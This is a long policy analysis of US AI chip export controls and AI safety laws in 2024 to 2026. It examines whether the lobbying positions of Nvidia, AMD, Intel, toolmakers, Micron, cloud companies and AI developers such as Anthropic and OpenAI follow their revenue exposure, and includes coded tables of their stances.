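On 8 November 2026, while Congress was deciding what to do about chip exports, Nvidia's board said it would investigate Jensen Huang's relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, the customer suspected of diverting chips to China. Huang resigned as chief executive, president and director on 12 November, a day after the *New York Times* reported another relationship, with an Nvidia executive who worked under him. The board made Colette Kress interim chief executive and appointed Harvey Jones as the company's first chair (Martin 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader*).

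Five days later the board set up a committee on export controls and had Nvidia's trade compliance team report to it (Bonifacic, 2026, *NVIDIA Establishes Export Control Committee Following Jensen Huang Resignation*). Huang told House investigators that Tim Teter, the general counsel, had been responsible for export compliance, customer checks and government relations, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). CBS News said Teter had also led the campaign to sell more chips to China. If both accounts are right, Nvidia had made the same person responsible for enforcing the export rules inside the company and for getting them loosened.

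Huang returned as Nvidia's chief executive on 23 November. *Jensen Huang is back as NVIDIA CEO* (Simons, 2026) quotes the board's explanation that its vote was unanimous and that "input from senior levels of the United States government" had satisfied it that his return posed no national security risk. *Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO after US government input* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that Trump welcomed the decision. Mollman and Feldman reported from Huang's Senate testimony that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board. The administration that decides on Nvidia's export licences had therefore helped to clear Huang's return.

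The House Foreign Affairs Committee and the House select committee on China questioned Huang under oath for nearly 12 hours on 1 December. *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes the 253-page transcript, which the committees released three days later. According to the Foreign Affairs Committee's summary, Huang could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how much revenue they brought in, what checks Nvidia had made on the company or why it had stopped selling to it. The committee's Republican majority, which wants tighter controls, wrote the summary, so the full transcript is better evidence of his answers.

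Huang's account of smuggling changed. In 2025, when he was not under oath, he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 1 December he said he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them, and at the Senate hearing two days later he said he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia's chips into China. The earlier denial had helped Nvidia, because the case for location tracking and stricter licensing depends on smuggling taking place. By June 2026 a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) was asking Teter and the head of the board's audit committee whether Nvidia's public statements on diversion had been accurate. It cited several Justice Department cases alleging smuggling through Malaysia and elsewhere.

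Several other accusations remain unproven:

| Claim | Who makes it | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smugglers are taking Nvidia's chips to China | Prosecutors and lawmakers | Huang agrees, under oath |
| Megaspeed diverted chips to China | Press reports and lawmakers | Unproven; US officials are investigating, and Huang says he did not believe it |
| Nvidia knowingly sold to smugglers | Some of its critics | Unproven; Huang denies it |
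| The Megaspeed executive worked for Chinese intelligence | US officials, according to press reports | Unproven; Huang says he did not believe it |
| Huang gave the executive confidential information | Critics | Huang denies it; House Republicans say the executive had unmonitored access to his devices at least once |
| Huang lied to the public and investors about chip sales | Senator Elizabeth Warren, in her opening statement | An accusation, with no finding |
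| Huang's return poses no national security risk | Nvidia's board | The government input behind it is not public |

In his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips "to any customer it believed was diverting". This denial leaves open whether Nvidia sold to a smuggler without believing it was one. The answers Huang could not recall bear directly on a separate question, whether Nvidia looked hard enough.

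### Where the defence bill stood

None of the three export bills was law on 5 December 2026. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). Senator Scott's approval allowed the export bills to be added to the final text, which Faisal reported could appear within days. Both chambers still had to pass that text, and the president had to sign it. The chairmen of the two House committees called for export legislation before the end of the year (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview*, 2026).

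Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested that the president might have to bargain with Congress over chip sales. Chip companies may prefer a bargain now to waiting for the next Congress. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and are already investigating Nvidia's sales to China and the administration's licensing, according to MLex's *US scrutiny of Nvidia AI chip exports to continue despite Huang's resignation*. The AI Overwatch Act would bar Blackwell chips but leave the H200 subject to case-by-case licences, and a company that expected a harsher bill next year might accept it.

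### Did Nvidia's position follow its sales?

Nvidia's licensed AI chip sales to China have fallen to almost nothing twice since 2025, which is unusually helpful for testing the claim.

The first time was between the H20 halt of April 2025 and the H200 deliveries of mid-2026. Nvidia's realised exposure was close to zero, so the revenue claim, if it means current sales, predicts that the company would have lost interest in export controls. But Nvidia accepted a levy on its Chinese revenue, welcomed the H200 decision and fought the GAIN AI Act. Mills reported that in September 2026 it was lobbying against the chip provisions of the defence bill. The main provision, the ban on Blackwell sales, would not have removed any existing revenue, because Nvidia had no permission to sell Blackwell chips to China and the bill did not restrict the H200.

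Nvidia's behaviour fits blocked revenue much better, because the company was defending possible future sales that the 18-month ban would have closed off. But a steady position also fits sincere belief, since someone who thinks selling to China serves the United States would think so whether sales were $25 billion or nothing. The record from April 2025 to September 2026 therefore counts against the narrowest version of the revenue claim but leaves blocked revenue and sincere belief about equally plausible.

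The second time began in November 2026, when Nvidia stopped shipping the H200, and its language did change. In his written testimony, Huang set out principles instead of making a request. He wrote that the world's AI infrastructure should use American technology, and that America should get the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country. He added that government sets policy and that Nvidia's job is to comply. Banks then asked how Huang could now say he supported the senator's bill.

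Pressure from Congress explains the change better than falling sales do, because Nvidia had not softened its position at all when its sales collapsed earlier. Both parties had turned on the company since September, and at the hearing Scott ordered Nvidia to preserve its records. Blocked revenue may have fallen too, though. In 2025 Nvidia could hope that Washington would reopen the market and that Chinese customers would return, but by late 2026 Beijing was holding back imports and Congress was about to ban the chips that customers wanted most.

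Nvidia's position itself may not have changed much. The House select committee announced in a press release that Huang had accepted the need for strong licensing rules. But Nvidia sold the H200 under licensing, and the AI Overwatch Act would replace licensing with a flat ban for Blackwell-class chips, so a company can support strong licensing and still oppose the act. Huang's principle of "America first" access also closely resembles the aim of the GAIN AI Act, which he had called harmful, except that Nvidia would apply the principle itself, without a statute to enforce it.

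Nvidia has taken a similar approach to tracking. In August 2025 it publicly rejected proposals to build remote shut-off switches and location tracking into its chips. It has since developed Fleet Intelligence, monitoring software that customers can choose to install, which Huang offered to the Senate as a tool against smuggling. The Chip Security Act would make such checks compulsory. In both cases Nvidia endorsed the goal but kept control of how to pursue it, so coding its position as support for the bill would be a mistake.

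Huang's testimony also affects how much weight governments should give his security arguments. According to the Foreign Affairs Committee, he told House investigators that he was not familiar with military uses of Nvidia's technology and would defer to the government on such matters. Yet for years he had been telling the government that selling to China served the national interest. He may sincerely believe this, but by his own account he formed that belief without much knowledge of the risks of those sales. The House select committee also reported that Huang would still sell to a company involved in a genocide if the sale were legal. If that is a fair summary by the chairmen of a longer exchange, Huang accepts no limit on Nvidia's sales except the law, which the company spends millions of dollars a year trying to influence.

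### AMD and Intel

AMD took the same side with less revenue at stake. It had designed the MI308 to fit the 2023 limits, as Nvidia had the H20, and in April 2025 both companies lost the right to sell these chips without a licence. AMD told investors that this would reduce its revenue that year by about $1.5 billion, which was roughly 4 per cent of its actual 2025 revenue. It then accepted the 15 per cent payment, and its chief executive, Lisa Su, said in December 2025 that AMD was ready to pay it. According to Mills, AMD was lobbying alongside Nvidia against the defence bill's chip provisions in September 2026.

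The direction of Nvidia's and AMD's positions fits their revenue exposure, and so does Nvidia's leading role in the public campaign. But the two companies sell the same kind of product to the same customers, so they would probably agree under any of the explanations. AMD has an extra reason to dislike a ban, because chips that Nvidia can't sell in China go to buyers elsewhere, where AMD is trying to win orders.

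Intel's case shows why a chipmaker's total share of revenue from China is a poor measure of its exposure to the AI chip rules. China supplied about 29 per cent of Intel's revenue in 2024, a larger share than at Nvidia or AMD. Nearly all of that came from ordinary processors for computers and servers, which the AI chip limits do not cover. Intel therefore had little to lose from the rules, although its total share would suggest that it should have opposed them most strongly. It did take part in the 2023 campaign. Pat Gelsinger, then its chief executive, argued that losing Chinese customers would leave Intel needing fewer factories in America. His argument was as much about future controls on Intel's ordinary processors as about AI chips.

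That fear was reasonable. In May 2024 the government revoked Intel's licence to sell laptop processors to Huawei, and Intel warned that its revenue for the quarter would fall below the middle of its forecast range. Intel's position after 2025 will be hard to interpret, because the government bought about a tenth of the company in August 2025. Intel owes its rescue partly to the White House, so it has an obvious reason not to fight the White House's export policy, however much it sells in China.

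### Why toolmakers prefer limits that bind everyone

Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, the three largest American toolmakers, stood to lose far more than AMD. When the October 2022 rules came out, Applied expected to lose up to $2.5 billion of sales in its next fiscal year, Lam $2 billion to $2.5 billion in 2023, and KLA $600 million to $900 million. These sums were roughly a tenth of annual revenue at Applied and Lam and somewhat less at KLA.

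The rules stopped sales to China's most advanced factories, but Chinese companies then bought heavily for factories making older kinds of chip, partly to stockpile before any further limits. By fiscal 2024 China accounted for 37 per cent of Applied's revenue, 42 per cent of Lam's and 43 per cent of KLA's, more than before the controls. Investors could learn little about the companies' total Chinese revenue from their estimates of lost sales, and the companies had become more exposed to the next rule.

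A toolmaker's preferences depend on whether a rule also binds its foreign competitors. In this invented example, an American and a foreign toolmaker each sell China $5 billion of tools a year, and each could fully replace the other:

| Rule | American firm's Chinese sales | Foreign firm's Chinese sales |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | $5bn | $5bn |
| Only the American firm bound | $0 | $10bn |
| Both firms bound | $0 | $0 |

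The American firm loses $5 billion under either ban, so revenue exposure predicts that it would oppose both equally. The theory of raising rivals' costs predicts that it would greatly prefer the ban that binds both firms, because a foreign competitor with another $5 billion a year can spend more on research and compete better for orders from TSMC, Samsung and Intel. Once the American firm is bound, extending the limits to its competitor costs it nothing, so supporting the extension makes sense under this theory. If the foreign firm's tools are a poor substitute, Chinese factories will wait or pay more, and the difference between the two bans shrinks.

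In public comments on the October 2023 rules, the Semiconductor Industry Association complained that foreign toolmakers could sell and service equipment in China that American firms could not, and it asked for allied governments to adopt matching controls. In 2024 the three American toolmakers were making the same complaint to officials in private, according to press reports at the time. The complaint had some basis. In October 2025 investigators for the House select committee on China reported that differences between American, Dutch and Japanese rules had let foreign toolmakers sell to Chinese companies that American ones could not supply. They also found that China had bought $38 billion of equipment from ASML, Tokyo Electron and the three American firms in 2024, about 39 per cent of the five companies' combined sales and 66 per cent more than in 2022.

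The committee and the toolmakers drew different conclusions from the same facts. The committee wanted broader bans for everyone, while a toolmaker could also end the unfairness by getting its own limits removed. A company that asks for multilateral controls may therefore be willing to accept a ban if its competitors face one too, or it may expect allied governments to refuse and the ban never to take effect. Under the codebook, its position counts as "support with changes" only if it says it would accept the limit once allies joined.

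The MATCH Act forces that choice, because American limits would apply to foreign toolmakers if allied governments did not align their own controls in time. American toolmakers can be expected to welcome the part that binds ASML and Tokyo Electron and resist any new limit on their own sales or servicing. A company that objected mainly to unfair competition would support the whole bill, while one concerned mainly with Chinese revenue would oppose it even though it removes the foreign advantage. A broad ban would be very costly for a company with around 40 per cent of its sales in China.

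### Micron's interest in its rivals' tools

Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips, buys its machines from the same toolmakers as its Chinese competitors. CXMT competes with it in working memory for computers and servers, and YMTC competes with it in storage chips for phones and drives. A ban on selling them advanced tools would not reduce Micron's sales, and it would slow the companies trying to undercut Micron. Micron gains when Applied or Lam can't sell to its competitors, just as Anthropic gains when Nvidia can't sell to Anthropic's competitors.

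In May 2023 Chinese regulators barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's products. Micron estimated that the ban endangered about half of its revenue from companies headquartered in China, or more than a tenth of its revenue worldwide. After the ban, the threat of retaliation for supporting tighter export controls was weaker, because Beijing had already carried out part of it.

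Reports that Micron has pressed for tighter tool controls fit this incentive well, but they describe private lobbying, and Micron takes no position in its filings. YMTC went further in a 2025 lawsuit, alleging that Micron had paid a public relations firm to spread false claims that YMTC's chips were a security threat. This is a competitor's allegation, not a court's finding. If Micron does back tool controls, revenue exposure would not explain it, since the controls neither remove nor restore any of its sales. A desire to raise rivals' costs would explain it, and so might a sincere belief that Chinese memory makers threaten American security.

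Micron and Nvidia both belong to the Semiconductor Industry Association, although Micron gains from keeping chipmaking tools out of China and Nvidia wants to sell there. The association usually asks for narrow controls coordinated with allies, a position general enough for both companies to accept.

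## Cloud companies and AI developers on export controls

Cloud companies and AI developers are in a similar position to Micron, because they buy the products that the controls restrict. Several of the big buyers spoke up about more than limits on countries where they sell their own services. If positions followed revenue exposure alone, they would have spoken up only about those limits and left the issue of chip sales to China to Nvidia.

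### How chip controls affect buyers

A ban on sales to China can help American buyers by leaving more chips for them. Suppose a manufacturer can produce 100 chips a year and sells 60 to American buyers, 30 to other countries and 10 to China. If it loses the Chinese orders and divides those chips among its remaining customers in proportion to what they already buy, American buyers get about 67, or 11 per cent more. They gain nothing if the manufacturer makes 90 chips instead. They also gain little if China was buying weaker chips that Americans don't want, unless the two kinds need the same limited memory and factory capacity.

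The amount of chip supply that ending sales to China could free for other buyers has varied widely. Anthropic told the Commerce Department in April 2025, citing a press report, that Chinese companies had ordered $16 billion of H20 chips before the licence requirement. That was equal to about 12 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2025. In the quarter that ended in July 2026, licensed H200 shipments to China were less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to EconoTimes, so ending them would have freed almost no supply for other buyers.

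A ban can also slow Chinese competitors, even if it frees no chips. AI developers gain most from this, because Chinese models compete with theirs. Cloud companies also gain where they compete with Alibaba or Tencent for customers.

Limits on chip exports to third countries, by contrast, restrict a cloud company's sales. The company sells computing from data centres near its customers, so it needs chips in Poland or Indonesia to earn revenue there. A developer that rents its computing power in the United States has much less to lose from such limits, and may gain if they keep chips in the United States.

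### The GAIN AI Act

Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers meet American demand before exporting advanced chips to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group that favours AI regulation, urged Congress to keep the act in that year's defence bill. It argued that shortages pushed smaller American buyers to the back of the queue, and noted that customers had already booked out Nvidia's Blackwell chips in late 2024.

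The act's corporate supporters were large chip buyers. The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic backed the act. According to Reuters, the report said that Microsoft had backed it publicly, while officials at Amazon's cloud unit had privately told Senate staff that they supported it. Reuters could not verify the report, and none of the three companies immediately responded to its questions. Microsoft's support is therefore the best documented, and Amazon's is the least well documented because it rests on private conversations.

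Nvidia led the opposition to the GAIN AI Act. It said the act would restrict competition and leave other countries with less computing power, and that the company did not deprive American customers to serve foreign ones. If that last claim is right, the act would have freed few chips for Americans and would mainly have made exports to China slower and riskier. *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, objected that the act would cover even older chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, urged Senate Republicans to drop the measure. Congress left it out of the final defence bill.

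A company with no chip sales to lose had no revenue reason to back the act's main provision. But the bill also had an exemption that could protect cloud revenue. investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia's China chip exports* (2025) reports that the corporate supporters favoured a clause letting "trusted entities" export chips without a government licence, which Microsoft and Amazon could have used to equip their data centres abroad. The act offered them priority at home and easier expansion overseas, while Nvidia would have borne most of the cost.

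The clause explains Anthropic's reported support less well, because Anthropic mostly rents computing power from cloud companies. It would have gained indirectly, since its cloud providers would have been better supplied with chips and its Chinese competitors would have had fewer.

ITI, the technology trade association to which Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon all belong, took a different position in September 2025. It warned that burdensome restrictions on chip exports, or on access to American cloud computing, could compromise the goal of an American-led AI industry abroad (ITI, 2025). ITI presents the letter as the collective opinion of its members, but using it to classify Microsoft's position on the GAIN AI Act would give the wrong result.

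### The country-tier rule

Nine months earlier, Microsoft had opposed much of another export control, the AI diffusion rule, which put most of the world in a middle tier with limits on imports of American chips. On 27 February 2025, Microsoft publicly asked the Trump administration to change the rule, GZERO Media reported.

In Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, Brad Smith named nine countries in the diffusion rule's middle tier where Microsoft and other American companies had significant data-centre operations, including Poland, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. Smith had just announced a $700 million expansion in Poland. Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, less than half of it outside the United States. The rule barred certified American cloud companies from placing more than a quarter of their AI computing power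 outside the United States and its closest allies, or more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country. Smith complained that customers in those countries could no longer be confident of buying the capacity they would need.

Microsoft wanted to abolish the rule's middle tier and numerical caps but keep its security standards for data centres and its restrictions on what adversaries could do with AI services. The caps threatened Microsoft's revenue, while the standards would have burdened its smaller foreign competitors more than Microsoft.

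Anthropic saw the same caps as a benefit. It argued that there were not enough chips and power equipment to build at full speed both in America and overseas, and that the caps would ensure that American firms built in America. It also noted that American AI developers were short of computing power. The submission rests mainly on national security, but these passages describe a commercial advantage for Anthropic, which rents computing power from American firms and needs more of it.

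Microsoft supported an export control that would have favoured it as a buyer but opposed another that would have restricted its sales. Anthropic supported both, and neither threatened its sales. The companies' interests explain this difference better than their general attitudes to export controls, since both describe China as a national security concern.

### Renting chips to Chinese companies

Until late 2026, American law did not settle whether Chinese companies could rent abroad the chips they could not buy. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (February 2026) cited a press report that Tencent had gained access to 15,000 Blackwell chips through Datasection, a Japanese cloud provider. The arrangement broke no rule because Tencent did not own the chips.

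The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to this kind of use. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) warned that it could significantly disrupt cloud companies' compliance work, because for nearly twenty years they had understood that providing computing power was not an export. A company renting out millions of machines by the hour would have to find out who was behind each large account and obtain a licence for some customers. The think tank IAPS, by contrast, argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version, S. 3519, defined cloud services too narrowly and should cover more of them.

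If positions followed revenue exposure, Amazon and Microsoft would have resisted the bill more than Google. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*, a vendor's guide, notes that Amazon and Microsoft offer cloud services inside China through local partners, while Google has no cloud presence there. The large cloud companies appear to have left the public argument to ITI, whose warning about access to American cloud computing covers this kind of bill. Microsoft came closest to taking its own position in February 2025, when it endorsed the diffusion rule's requirement that certified operators prevent adversaries from using advanced AI services.

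The companies may have stayed quiet because they had little at stake. The bill would mainly give BIS clear authority to act, and the cost to each company would depend on how BIS used that authority. BIS's November 2026 rule exempted qualifying American buyers, so American cloud companies had less reason to oppose it than Datasection did.

In its policy paper *2028* (May 2026), Anthropic asked the government to close Chinese developers' access to foreign data centres. It cited a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their best models on restricted American chips in South-East Asia. The anti-smuggling agreements it had wanted from some middle-tier countries in 2025 would also have covered remote access from China.

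| Company | GAIN AI Act | Country-tier rule | Limits on Chinese rental of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Support | Support with changes (looser) | Support, as part of the tier rule |
| Amazon | Support, reported and private | No line | No line |
| Google | No position reported | Oppose | No line |
| Meta | No position reported | No line | No line |
| OpenAI | No line | Support with changes (looser) | No line |
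| Anthropic | Support, reported | Support with changes (tighter) | Support |

The codes are the ones used for the comment dockets, and again one coder's judgement.

### Google, Meta and OpenAI

Google's record fits its business fairly well. It opposed the diffusion rule, which threatened its foreign data centres, and took no reported position on the GAIN AI Act. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and depends less on Nvidia than Microsoft does, so priority access to Nvidia's chips mattered less to it. But Amazon also designs its own chips, called Trainium, and reportedly supported the act, so chip design can't be the whole explanation. Google also began supplying TPUs to other companies on a large scale in 2025, which gave it some reason to be wary of a law that would set which customers chipmakers serve first.

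Meta's silence is harder to explain with the supply argument. It buys many Nvidia chips for its own use, rents few of them out, and would have gained priority like any other American buyer. One possible reason is that Meta earned about $18 billion from advertisers based in China in 2024, around 11 per cent of its revenue. Chip controls do not affect that income, but Meta might prefer not to lead a campaign against Chinese buyers when it has so much to lose if US-China relations worsen. This is only a guess, since Microsoft also does business in China and still backed the act.

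In its Action Plan submission of March 2025, OpenAI asked for tighter chip controls on China. By August its chief executive, Sam Altman, was telling reporters that he doubted export controls would work, because China could build its own factories or find other ways round them. Neither revenue exposure nor raising rivals' costs explains this change, since OpenAI still competed with Chinese developers and still needed chips. The change does bring OpenAI closer to the administration, which had reversed its halt on H20 exports in July. Nvidia announced its plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in September, after Altman's remark.

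### Anthropic's case for controls

Anthropic bases its main argument on scaling laws, the observed tendency of AI models to improve predictably with more computing power and data. If computing power is the main limit on Chinese developers and the best chips come from American designs, a chip ban directly limits how good Chinese models can become. Anthropic quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who called the embargo on advanced chips his company's main constraint and said Chinese developers might need up to four times as much computing power for the same result. It also cited an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group, which found that since late 2021 American developers had increased their training computation about fivefold each year, and Chinese developers about threefold.

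The 2028 paper also forecasts that Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic uses this forecast to answer Jensen Huang's claim that a ban hands the market to Huawei, arguing that Huawei produces too little to fill the gap. Anthropic concludes that tighter controls and a crackdown on copying could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

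Anthropic also argues for export controls on safety grounds. It says a close race would push companies to release models without enough testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. It reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. On this view, a wide lead gives American developers time to be careful. But a chip ban does not require them to use the time that way, and they also race one another.

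Another problem is that Anthropic treats opposite results as support for the same policy. It credits the controls when Chinese models lag, and blames smuggling, rented chips and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) when they catch up. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked above most American models, according to ChinaTechNews' *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models, He's Against Selling Chips* (2026). That could mean the controls failed, or that they would have worked with better enforcement. Anthropic's explanation has evidence behind it, including federal charges over $2.5 billion of servers allegedly diverted to China. It would be more convincing if Anthropic said in advance what result would count against the controls.

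Anthropic's advice has changed in one respect. In April 2025 it wanted to keep caps on the chips that most countries could buy, but by May 2026 it was asking the government to "champion the export of American AI", including hardware. The two requests are compatible if exports go to secure data centres in friendly countries, but Anthropic's emphasis moved towards the Trump administration's export policy and a bigger market for its own models.

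### Is Anthropic's support cheap?

A sceptic would say that a tighter ban costs Anthropic nothing directly, since the company does not offer Claude in China, and may leave it with more chips and weaker rivals. If so, most of Anthropic's statements on chips are weak evidence of what it believes.

Anthropic's treatment of Chinese-owned customers is better evidence, because it did cost money. On 4 September 2025, the company said in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that firms from China and other places it did not serve were still reaching its models through subsidiaries elsewhere. It stopped serving any company more than half owned by entities in those places. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) cites an Anthropic executive's estimate to the Financial Times that the lost revenue would be in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars".

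If that means $100 million to $300 million a year, Anthropic gave up 2 to 6 per cent of the roughly $5 billion it earned in 2025. That would be at least as large a share as the 2 per cent of revenue that Nvidia was earning from licensed sales to China in late 2026, and no law required Anthropic to give it up.

There are reasons to discount the sum. An unnamed executive at Anthropic, which benefits from looking principled, gave it without specifying a period, and nobody outside the company could check it. In an AFP report carried by Dawn, Nicholas Cook, a lawyer with long experience in China, said the immediate commercial effect "may be modest" because American providers already faced barriers there and Chinese groups had been choosing local models. Anthropic also had a commercial motive for the cut-off. It has since accused Chinese developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy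 its models' abilities, and refusing Chinese-owned customers makes such copying harder. Even so, a company that cared only about near-term revenue would probably have kept the paying customers and closed only the suspicious accounts.

A second piece of evidence against the purely commercial reading came in July 2026, when American officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weights models. Such a ban would have cost Anthropic nothing and removed some of its cheapest competitors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ban in a statement on 27 July. He conceded that it "would protect US AI companies from competition", but said this had never been the goal. Anthropic argued instead for a chip ban, action against distillation and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models.

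If Anthropic were trying to raise its rivals' costs, it would be expected to support the ban. However, it was responding to accusations that it wanted such a ban, and the measures it preferred would still burden Chinese developers. Compulsory tests could also be harder on companies that release their weights, because they cannot withdraw a published model that fails a test. Anthropic did not sign the industry letter defending open models. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed it at the start, and OpenAI joined soon after.

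### Nvidia's criticism and Nvidia's money

Nvidia has attacked Anthropic's position in public since at least the spring of 2025. Anthropic wrote in *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), a summary of its comment on the diffusion rule, that smugglers had hidden processors in false baby bumps and packed chips with live lobsters. An Nvidia spokesperson replied that American firms should focus on innovation instead of telling "tall tales" about large, heavy and sensitive equipment. In June, Huang told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and accused him of believing AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called the accusation a lie.

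Nvidia had a point about Anthropic's examples, but not about smuggling itself. The article that Anthropic's comment cites for the fake baby bump case concerns more than 200 Intel processors for ordinary computers, which no AI chip rule covered. Another case in the comment involved 53,000 chips worth $12 million, or about $226 each, roughly a hundredth of the price of an H100 on Anthropic's own figures. Neither case shows that smugglers were moving advanced AI chips. The comment's stronger example was a $390 million fraud case in Singapore over servers. Huang later accepted under oath that smuggling was taking place.

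On 18 November 2025, seven months after that exchange, Nvidia committed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft committed up to $5 billion. Anthropic in turn promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, running on Nvidia's chips. Some of the investment arrived in Anthropic's February 2026 funding round. The following month, Huang said it would probably be Nvidia's last investment in Anthropic before the company went public.

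Anthropic's position on chip exports did not visibly change in the months after Nvidia invested in the company. On 20 January 2026, when the government was about to give Nvidia the approval it wanted to sell the H200 to China, Amodei called the idea "crazy" and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026).

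Anthropic may have softened its position in the spring. The 2028 paper, published in May, praises Nvidia among the companies that built America's lead. Its recommendations cover smuggling, foreign data centres and chipmaking tools, but don't include ending licensed H200 sales. Its pessimistic scenario does, however, partly blame looser controls. Any softening had ended by July, when Amodei wrote that the United States should not sell powerful chips to China at all.

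The investment is still a limited test. Anthropic's revenue exposure stayed near zero, so the revenue explanation did not predict a change in its position. Nvidia's influence was also weaker than the $10 billion figure suggests. Amazon and Google had already invested in Anthropic and supply it with chips of their own design, so it could withstand a dispute with Nvidia better than most developers could. Nvidia invested after seven months of public disagreement, presumably because gaining a large customer mattered more to it than avoiding public criticism from that customer. The episode makes it unlikely that Anthropic says whatever its investors want. But it does not show whether Anthropic acted from belief or from a continuing interest in weaker Chinese rivals, since either would have kept its position steady.

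Export controls on Anthropic's own models are a harder test because they did threaten its sales. Hsiao (2026), in *US AI export crackdown on Anthropic sparks global push for sovereign AI*, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Amodei a letter on 12 June 2026. Hsiao calls this the most aggressive federal intervention yet against a leading AI company. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about its Fable 5 model, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Fourteen months before the letter, Anthropic had asked the same department to restrict exports of certain model weights. Microsoft, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud, objected to how the government was acting. Brad Smith complained that the industry had "regulation without transparent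 or complete rules", according to Fortune (2026).

Six weeks after the letter, Anthropic repeated its call for a complete ban on powerful chips for China. It could treat this issue separately from the controls on its own models, even though its recent experience with those controls might have made it warier of the department that runs them, because relaxing the rules on Nvidia's chips would not have freed its models. Support for a chip rule that raised Anthropic's own costs, such as one that made its cloud suppliers' computing more expensive, would be stronger evidence that it believes in chip controls, but no chip control so far has clearly raised its costs.

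## AI developers on safety laws

Safety laws raise developers' own costs, while chip controls mostly do not, so safety laws are a better test of whether a company will support a rule that costs it money. Between 2024 and 2026 the main developers could take sides on six measures. Five are American: California's SB 1047 and SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and federal preemption of state laws. The sixth is the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. A company that follows the code can show that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act.

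### Seven companies and six measures

The grid uses the same codes as the comment dockets, and again one coder assigned them.

| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 | EU code | Federal preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Oppose (Aug 2024) | Silent on the bill (2025); support with changes, tighter (Aug 2026) | Support (stated Sept 2026) | Support (2026) | Signed (Aug 2025) | Support (Mar 2025) |
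| Anthropic | Support with changes, looser (July 2024); cautious support (Aug 2024) | Support (Sept 2025) | Support (stated June 2026) | Support (2026) | Signed (Aug 2025) | Oppose (June 2025) |
| Google | Oppose (2024) | Silent; its trade association opposed (2025) | Silent; trade associations opposed (2025) | No line | Signed (Aug 2025) | Support (Mar 2025) |
| Meta | Oppose (2024) | Silent on the bill; welcomed the law (Sept 2025) | Silent; trade associations opposed (2025) | No line | Refused (July 2025) | Support (Mar 2025) |
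| Microsoft | Oppose, reported (Aug 2024) | No line | No line | No line | Signed (Aug 2025) | Support, reported (June 2025) |
| Amazon | No line | No line | No line | No line | Signed (Aug 2025) | Support (Mar 2025) |
| xAI | Support, in Elon Musk's own post (Aug 2024) | Silent | Silent | No line | Signed the safety chapter only (July 2025) | Silent |

The "Silent" codes come from the Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025), which records where a developer had no public stance or only its trade associations spoke. The institute campaigns for strict AI regulation, and its report did not cover Microsoft or Amazon. "No line" means only that the sources behind the table contain no statement by the company, which may still have made one. Microsoft's code on SB 1047 comes from Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation*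 (2024), which lists Microsoft's letter to lawmakers alongside letters from Meta and Google. Its code on preemption comes from a Financial Times report that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the ten-year moratorium on state laws.

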